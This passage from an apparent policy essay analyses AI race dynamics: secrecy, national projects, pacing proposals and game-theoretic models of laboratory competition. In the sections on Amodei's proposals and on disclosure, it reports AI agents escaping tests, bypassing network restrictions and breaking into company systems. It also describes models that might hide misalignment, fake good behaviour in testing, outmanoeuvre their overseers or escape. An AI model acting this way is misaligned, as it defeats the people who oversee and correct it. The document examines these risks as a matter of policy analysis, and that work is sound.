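In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. The chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m × kᵢ) / (exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95 percent chance if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model. When m is low, cutting corners buys little, and both states stay careful.

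Emery-Xu and colleagues find that learning their own capabilities never makes states safer. Making both states' capabilities public can reduce or increase the risk. If the states turn out to be far apart, they compete less, since the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. If they turn out to be close, they neglect safety to get ahead. This second effect outweighs the first when enmity is high and small leads are very decisive, so secrecy is then safer. In the case they illustrate, publicity is safer when m, which measures how decisive a small lead is, is below about 6, because a close race then depends partly on luck and both sides have less reason to neglect safety.

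This complicates the argument for a secret lead, because its supporters want a wide gap, and publicity about capabilities tends to help when the gap is wide. A leader that is far ahead might do best to hide how its systems work but show what they can do. If its rival is close behind, showing those capabilities could start a scramble. Both models also assume that capabilities are fixed, so they leave out the main purpose of secrecy in Aschenbrenner's argument, which is to stop the rival from catching up.

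Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since nobody can measure how decisive a lead was in each.

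Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be more decisive when researchers can predict how effort will turn into progress. Physicists in 1939 and 1940 estimated that a bomb would need anywhere from one pound to 44 tons of uranium, and many still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American government was much more confident that a bomb was possible. AI developers who are sure that more computing power will produce a better model probably think their situation resembles that of 1942.

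### A closed national project

Aschenbrenner does not think companies can keep their secrets from a determined state. In another essay, *The Project*, he predicts that the leading American laboratories will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power, and that the government will take charge. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and as much protection as the most secure military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and work in rooms designed to prevent eavesdropping. He also wants a government chain of command because he does not think company executives should control such a powerful weapon.

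In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how to set up and protect such a program, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project may be misleading. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that a government would want to lock everyone else out if AGI were a single machine that could do anything on command. But if AI is used in thousands of products, as electricity is, a government can protect AI's military uses without controlling the whole industry. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that Washington's commercial deals and looser export controls have so far departed from the security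 response he predicted.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

Aschenbrenner's best historical evidence for secrecy also comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and ruled it out. With no published result to correct the error, the German programme turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

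*Are you really in a race?* gives other reasons for the German failure. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942 because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. It also needed the materials and workers for other weapons, and its leading physicist could not guarantee that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The graphite error may still have mattered, since a better design might have shortened the estimate. But for the last three years of the war in Europe, the United States was racing against a rival that had dropped out. The essay argues that the race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. Secrecy did not preserve the American lead, because Soviet spies inside the project helped their country test a bomb in 1949.

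The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when it raced to close a gap in long-range missiles that did not exist. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles within a few years, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, believed he was working to prevent a nuclear attack. But Khrushchev had been bluffing. In June 1961 a secret American estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about 40 American ones.

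In both cases, better information about the rival would have weakened the case for hurrying. The essay also mentions an error in the other direction, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build its first atomic bomb and it took four. A country can also be wrong to assume its rivals aren't racing, so the history mainly supports finding out whether they are.

### How much the lead is worth

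Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice facing two countries as a table of payoffs. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

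In the supporters' version, a country does better by racing whatever the other country does, but in the revised version, it gains nothing by racing if the other holds back.

They assign a lower payoff to both sides racing because AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. They list systems that escape control, misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to machines, and a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb. Technical safety work mainly addresses the first. The others also need laws and agreements, which take time and public debate, and secrecy makes that debate harder. Racing also harms technical safety work. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

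Racing alone is less worthwhile because the winner may not be able to dominate its rivals. Progress could be gradual enough that each new system is only slightly better than a rival's. The leader might then need to be many generations ahead to dominate them, and rivals could prevent it from gaining that lead by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres.

Supporters can reply that a lead can be worth having even if it doesn't bring world domination, because it could give a democracy enough strength to resist threats and bargain over safety rules. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for trying to win regardless of the consequences.

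Aschenbrenner's argument has a related tension. If a lead of a few months is decisive, giving up six months for safety is dangerous, but if it isn't, falling slightly behind is less worrying and there is less reason to race. Only a long lead resolves this, since a country two years ahead can give up six months and keep a decisive advantage. The strategy therefore depends heavily on lasting secrecy.

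### Whether the leader would slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its lead to take more care because it knows exactly how far ahead it is and how dangerous its system is. A real leader would have to guess both. If its rivals are also secretive, it may overestimate their progress, as American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force, and refuse to stop even though it is years ahead.

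The leader may also break its promise to prioritize safety. OpenAI once committed 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that the company did not keep this commitment, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Governments are not necessarily more reliable. Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would make safety a priority, but Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

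Supporters could answer by proposing a law that commits the leader in advance to a delay when a system passes a certain test. Inspectors with security clearances could check that the delay happened without revealing methods to rivals. Using the lead to slow down would then be a planned contingent action, as RDM recommends, rather than a hope. People who would keep racing cannot give this answer, because they do not plan to slow down. Someone would still have to enforce the law when doing so seems most damaging.

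### Whether racing provokes rivals

Under the revised payoffs, a country still does better by racing if the other is certain to race, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, partly because a catastrophe could be much worse than a rival's victory. They reply that no country is certain to race, and that a country is more likely to race if it sees its opponent racing.

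A rival that believed it was about to lose permanently might attack as well as speed up its own work. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that an opponent would gain a decisive advantage. They also give reasons why a rival might not attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on either's data centres extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible, rapid takeoff could persuade a government that waiting was worse than attacking.

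Hiding the lead could prevent this, as secrecy helped South Africa avoid a strong reaction to its bombs. But a national AI project would be much harder to hide, because China would notice if Congress spent trillions on chips and power stations. China would know that a race was under way but not how far ahead the United States was, and might assume the worst. The Soviet Union made that mistake in the 1970s, when it assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons. It built the largest biological weapons programme in history after the Americans had ended theirs.

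Once such a race begins, the danger may not stop it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy a system that could ruin both. The harm each player suffers from a catastrophe is the same whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. A worse catastrophe therefore gives neither player a reason to wait. This result assumes that a player can't reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting. Supporters of using a lead for safety work believe that a leader can use the extra time to make its own system safer. If they are right, the danger does not cancel out for the leader, though it may for a follower who expects the leader to be reckless.

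The case for racing therefore depends a good deal on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race comes mostly from people and organisations associated with the United States. They also point out that the United States government has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. A secret Chinese project could also show few public signs, so public evidence cannot settle whether China is racing. American intelligence agencies could learn more, but they would need to report a rival's lack of progress as readily as its successes, and in the late 1950s their estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong for several years.

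## The case for slowing down together

A country that races because it fears its rival might prefer that both slow down. By late 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies were saying much the same about their competition with one another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how each company can slow its own work but not the others', so they all move faster than any of them thinks wise.

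### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signers wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. IFP has since recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

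Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because AI agents at OpenAI had recently escaped from their tests. Between May and July, those agents bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

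Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction.

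Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Current models can do both, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks it would be impossible to arrange, would delay large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

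The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow development much more. It relies on what a Lawfare podcast describes as extreme transparency between the United States and China about AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for example by writing rules that keep out new competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. It notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside the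 company.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. It also accepted evaluators before any law required it to. Support from Altman and Musk, whose companies were competing with Anthropic, makes it less likely that the proposal is simply a way for one company to stay ahead. But all three run large, established companies, so their agreement does not show that the rules would be fair to new companies.

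The charge is strongest against limits that treat every company alike, because if all companies slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. This is a good reason for legislators, not companies, to write the limits and for people with no stake in the companies to enforce them. The charge does not show that racing is safe, and Karpf does not claim that it is.

### A model of the takeoff

Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI laboratories by modeling each one through the takeoff period. A laboratory going at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent to make its models more capable and 5 percent to research safety.

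Capability, F, runs from 0 at the beginning of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K),

where K is the laboratory's total computing power, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. Better models help with research, so Gan makes φ ten times as high at the end as at the beginning. The square root means that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed. K doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does.

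Progress therefore accelerates. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and capability doesn't reach the halfway point until about month 15. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only about three months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard rate at any moment is

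(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing) × exp(−S),

and the danger of advancing grows with the speed of progress. A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at each later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay therefore pays only if this learning outweighs the extra months of exposure. If safety research taught nobody anything, even a common rule would not slow development.

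### How much a common rule changes

The common rule in Gan's model sets one research share for every laboratory, choosing the one that is best for all of them together.

| Who sets the speed | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
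| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even at a 0.06 percent share of computing power, because the stock of chips is growing rapidly. If computing power doubles every six months for 69 months, it grows to about 2,900 times its original size, and 0.06 percent of it is then more than the laboratory's entire computing power at the start. For the same reason, small cuts achieve little. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

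A 12-month delay achieves about 40 percent of the possible reduction in risk with less than a quarter of the full delay, so the first year is especially valuable. But it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, which is terrible. Amodei wants a year or two and says that pacing does not mean halting training, so his plan is much closer to the 12-month rule than to the 69-month one. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, Amodei's plan would help substantially but leave most of the danger.

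A careful laboratory acting alone achieves only about a quarter of what it would achieve if every laboratory had to match its pace. Its rivals slow down somewhat but still put 35 percent of their computing power into capability research.

### Why each laboratory keeps racing

Suppose N laboratories are equally far along and one of them considers finishing a month later. If they all finished a month later, the total hazard would fall by V. Each laboratory causes 1/N of the hazard, so one laboratory's delay would reduce it by only V/N.

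Delay has two costs for the laboratory. Money that arrives later is worth less, and r is the monthly rate at which its value falls. The laboratory also becomes less likely to win commercial leadership, which Gan calls the prize. Let k measure how much an early finish helps: each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by exp(k). When all are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about

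k × (1/N) × (N − 1)/N.

How much this hurts depends on the size of the prize. Let p be the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, with the rest divided equally among laboratories whether they win or not. The loss is then k(N − 1)p/N, as a fraction of what the laboratory expects to receive. It accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N.

Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

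The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a month of delay must achieve before a racing laboratory will accept it. Gan uses three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, k = 0.075 and p = 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month, so a month of delay must lower H by about 0.083.

A common rule delays all the laboratories at once, so nobody's odds of winning change. Because the laboratories together get the whole of V, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent. Racing laboratories therefore refuse delays whose benefits would be up to 33 times the loss to the industry as a whole.

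This also explains why a voluntary promise would fail in the model. At the common rule's slow pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25 percent, far below the racing hurdle, so each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

Competition for the prize and the tendency to ignore harm to others reinforce each other. If finishing early no longer helped a laboratory win the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If laboratories still competed but each counted all the hazard its own research caused, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to competition for the prize, averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed.

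The common rule maximises the laboratories' combined payoff. It leaves out their customers, who would wait longer for better models, and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. In that sense, a cartel of AI companies would choose the same rule, and Gan avoids claiming that exempting an agreement to follow it from competition law would be harmless. A government that counted everyone's interests might choose a faster or slower pace.

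### What Gan assumes

Gan took three of the model's inputs, the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies, from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan also chose the 50 percent research share and then set k so that racing laboratories would choose it. The model therefore shows how much slower the same laboratories would go under a common rule if competition produced an 18-month takeoff, but it cannot show that competition would produce one.

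Gan's estimate of the benefit of safety research also rests on a judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce it. Gan also makes assumptions about the growth of computing power, the size of the prize and how the hazard is divided between running models and improving them. The model includes no danger after the takeoff ends, which in effect assumes that AI that surpasses top experts will be under control by then.

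The basic result holds when some of these numbers change. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a smaller reduction because there was less risk to remove. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84 months, and the risk is again about 4 percent.

The fit fails if the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of k then makes laboratories settle on a 50 percent research share. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure and delay is worth less. If Gan keeps k at its original value for a 9-month takeoff, laboratories put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. In this case, competition pushes laboratories beyond the speed that Gan assumed.

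The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because the risk is then too low to keep laboratories from exceeding the assumed speed, even without a prize for finishing first. It fails as well if the 12-month pause leaves a risk above about 49 percent, or if running existing models causes more than about 79 percent of the hazard.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

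The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of protection. Companies would monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Gan notes that the text allows these steps to become law later.

None of the four layers changes the racing hurdle. Each laboratory still chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research and improves its chance of winning by going faster. Making the Accord compulsory would not help, because the law would enforce the audits but let the laboratories set their own speed.

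Audits could still make companies take more care. Gan tests this by raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The laboratories respond by putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but with a common rule and the same safety effort it would fall to 4 percent. Laboratories also speed up if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, because they feel safer. The risk then falls to 66 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach at an unchanged speed.

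The model doesn't account for the quality of the audits. Good auditors might catch a dangerous AI system that a company would otherwise release. They could also provide some of the inspection that a later limit on speed would need, which would make the Accord more useful than its direct effect in the model suggests.

### When companies might slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share once and keep it, but real companies can watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether this flexibility could allow two profit-seeking firms to slow down without government intervention.

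Each firm can move at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits forever. The rate of disaster stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. A firm that paces moves at the same speed as the threshold.

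In their examples, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a rate of 1. Take a safety speed of one half. If both firms race instead of pacing, they each advance faster by one half, so their profits grow faster by

½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5.

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing sacrifices more, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. It gives up

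½ × 2 = 1.0.

Fudenberg and Koh compare these two cutoffs with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing rate.

| Effective hazard | What can last | What it would take to slow both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | A limit that neither firm wants |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing | Confidence that the other will also slow down |
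| Above 1.0 | Only pacing | Each firm's fear of losing its own profits |

"Can last" means that neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other sticks to its own. The firms count only their own profits, so even in the top row a race might be very bad for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about that harm would be more willing to slow down.

Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. Impatience makes pacing harder to sustain, and companies with large bills to pay may be impatient. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026.

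The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks, because firms that follow the pacing strategy do not slow down from every starting point. If safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, since it would give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to disaster. Pachocki's warning that no laboratory has adequate alignment and monitoring suggests that safety is already behind, though nobody knows how far behind it is by the model's measure.

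### Refusing to slow alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the middle row of the table, the problem is instead a lack of trust, because each firm would slow down if it expected the other to, but races if it expects the other to race.

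Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9. Under their formulas, two firms that are tied at the safety threshold each get a payoff of 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace forever and about 0.345 if both race forever, so both would prefer to pace.

Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. The leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold, and the rival has 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it removes the risk only until the rival catches up. The two then race as before, but without the leader's advantage. Slowing gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but a profit-seeking firm would still refuse to slow. If the leader expected the rival to slow down after catching up, slowing would lead to permanent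 safety.

Governments can face the same problem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that must either race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both states fear losing control enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, they may need to trust each other in order to pause, or the leader may pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake. When they are nearly level and care more about losing to the other than about catastrophe, both race. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. These are weak evidence of what the United States and Chinese governments fear, because their leaders may not share the views of scientists or the public.

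### Hidden progress

Trust is harder to maintain when companies can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model and its rival can see it. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret for that long. With a safety speed of one half, it builds a lead of L/2 before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races too, the firm keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game.

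Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay in detecting cheating. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. In between, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only when the delay is within a certain limit. This limit can fall sharply as the hazard falls, so firms that fear a disaster less must be able to catch each other cheating sooner. For example, if the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety and the discount rate is 3, as in the paper's examples, the formula gives a limit of 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. Here, a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability in one unit of time.

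This makes a strong case for Amodei's embedded evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who track internal research could shorten or remove the delay. But their findings must reach someone who can respond in time, such as rivals or a regulator who can impose penalties. An evaluator who reports only to the company's own managers would not deter it from cheating.

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion, since teams that discover a rival is close may cut corners. The results differ because each team in those models chooses its level of safety only once, so its rivals can't punish it later for taking risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can change speed at any time. A firm has less to gain from starting a sprint if it knows its rival will soon notice and sprint too.

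Whether more visibility helps therefore depends on what companies can do with the information. If they have no way to coordinate, publishing a ranking of their capabilities could encourage close competitors to speed up. But if they have agreed on a pace, they can support the agreement by showing that they are keeping to it. The agreement works only if companies can respond to a secret lead before it becomes decisive. If takeoff is so fast that a few weeks settle the outcome, a response might come too late, and companies would again be in something like Armstrong and colleagues' race.

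The deterrent could also start a race between two companies that were both keeping their promises. In the strategy that supports pacing when there is a delay, a firm that sees evidence of cheating races forever. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always see their rival's past progress accurately, but real inspectors can misread a training run or a sudden purchase of chips and raise a false alarm.

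## The case for disclosing capabilities and dangers

Evaluators who enforce a speed limit must see what a company is building, but a developer can also disclose things to other developers, defenders or the public. It can publish its research, which mostly helps other developers. It can reveal or release its internal models, and outsiders who get access can judge them. It can also warn people about a danger it has found, which gives them time to protect themselves. Rivals learn something from each kind of disclosure, so supporters have to justify each one separately.

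### Publishing research

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) examined what would happen if developers promptly released their source code and published their algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected this to help in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. His main worry was the final stage of a race to superintelligence.

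Developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader's advantage may then be too short for it to stop and make its system controllable. The leader would also fall behind if it used a safety method that made its system much less useful, such as one that made it run a hundred times slower. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

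Openness lets outside researchers study the most advanced systems. Their work could make those systems both more capable and safer, though Bostrom suggests that safety may gain more. Developers quickly find out whether a system works, but they can easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, and outsiders could correct them.

Openness should also serve one of OpenAI's original aims, which was to make it harder for one group to keep all the benefits of AI. But if superintelligence needs only one more idea and everything else is public, a small group could supply that idea and take control. Some people hope that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom replies that laboratories sharing the same code might build systems with the same flaw.

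His conclusions depend on what a developer shares:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if this reveals little about anything else |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Algorithms and source code | Less costly at an early stage, dangerous near the end |

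A developer could therefore publish its research early on and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, nobody can rely on its promise to share the benefits.

Gan's model of full openness leads to almost the opposite conclusion. When every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all of them work from the same frontier and none can gain a head start by going faster.

Sharing also makes each laboratory take account of the whole danger. If one of N equal laboratories does more research, the shared frontier advances 1/N as far as it would if they all did. Everyone finishes sooner and faces more risk, but both effects are 1/N as large. The laboratory is therefore as willing to accept delay for safety as it would be under a rule that bound them all.

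With Gan's figures, the reduction in hazard needed to justify another month of delay falls from 8.25 percent to 0.25 percent under full openness. Removing the contest for the prize but keeping findings private would lower it only to 0.75 percent. In that case, laboratories would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research, compared with 0.06 percent under full openness.

Late publication and private research restore some of the incentive to race. Gan adds that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

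The two analyses differ mainly in their assumptions about who shares the research. Gan assumes that all laboratories are alike and fear a catastrophe, while Bostrom expects some developers to be reckless. Actual releases are closer to Bostrom's case, because companies publish some of their work and use the rest to keep competing. These partial releases may help rivals catch up without removing anyone's reason to race. Gan's result is therefore a weak argument for publishing somewhat more capability research than companies do now.

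### Revealing internal models

A developer can keep its methods secret and still tell the public what its best models can do. Daniel Kokotajlo argues for this in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first company with AGI to hide it for some months while using it to build stronger systems. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up, and being shut down.

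Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their concerns to act on. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that these people believe is aligned. Some failures are easy to notice and fix, but a capable system might hide others, and a single hidden failure could cause a catastrophe.

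If the system did obey its developers, the same small group would have unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo once hoped to prevent this by making sure good people built AGI first. He now thinks even good people would be tempted. They might, for instance, ask their AI how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their internal models' test scores once the scores pass a set level. Companies would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use the models under close monitoring, and would publish their reasons for thinking they were not endangering anyone. Employees could criticise those reasons in public without asking permission. The model weights would stay secret. He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems, although the same few people would still make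 the decisions.

A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that disclosure would spread power. The commenter argues that whoever sets the system's goals has the power, and that if the President learned about the system, the government could take over that role. They see no existing institution through which humanity as a whole could choose the goals. This is a good objection to relying on disclosure alone, but people still have a better chance of stopping a system's misuse if they know about the system.

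The other main objection is that announcements make rivals speed up. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Kokotajlo may underestimate how much rivals respond to news. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Even a company working at full capacity can move people and chips to something a competitor seems to have shown is possible. But OpenAI was responding to a rumour, so official silence would not have prevented that effort.

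### Releasing models without delay

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) recommends that companies not hold back a finished model from the public unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model.

Safety testing often focuses on a model's release, but by then the company's researchers may already be using the model to build its successor. If the model has goals that its developers did not intend, it could pass them on to the successor, which might be capable enough to fake good behaviour during testing, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also put the company under pressure to release the successor. The AI Futures Project therefore wants safety efforts to start with internal use. It would even prefer companies to release a model that can nearly automate AI research before using it for that research.

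Delaying a release also gives society less time to understand what AI can do and forces safety researchers outside the company to work with weaker models. The AI Futures Project thinks giving early access to a few partners misses most of the benefits of a full release.

One objection to public release is that criminals can use the model too. The AI Futures Project accepts that delaying release probably reduces the immediate danger from the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. It finds the effect over the following one to five years unclear. Gradual releases let defenders learn what to expect, while a long delay followed by a large jump in capability could catch them unprepared.

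Release can also help rivals, who may use a model for their own research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). The AI Futures Project thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback. It suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has started trying to do.

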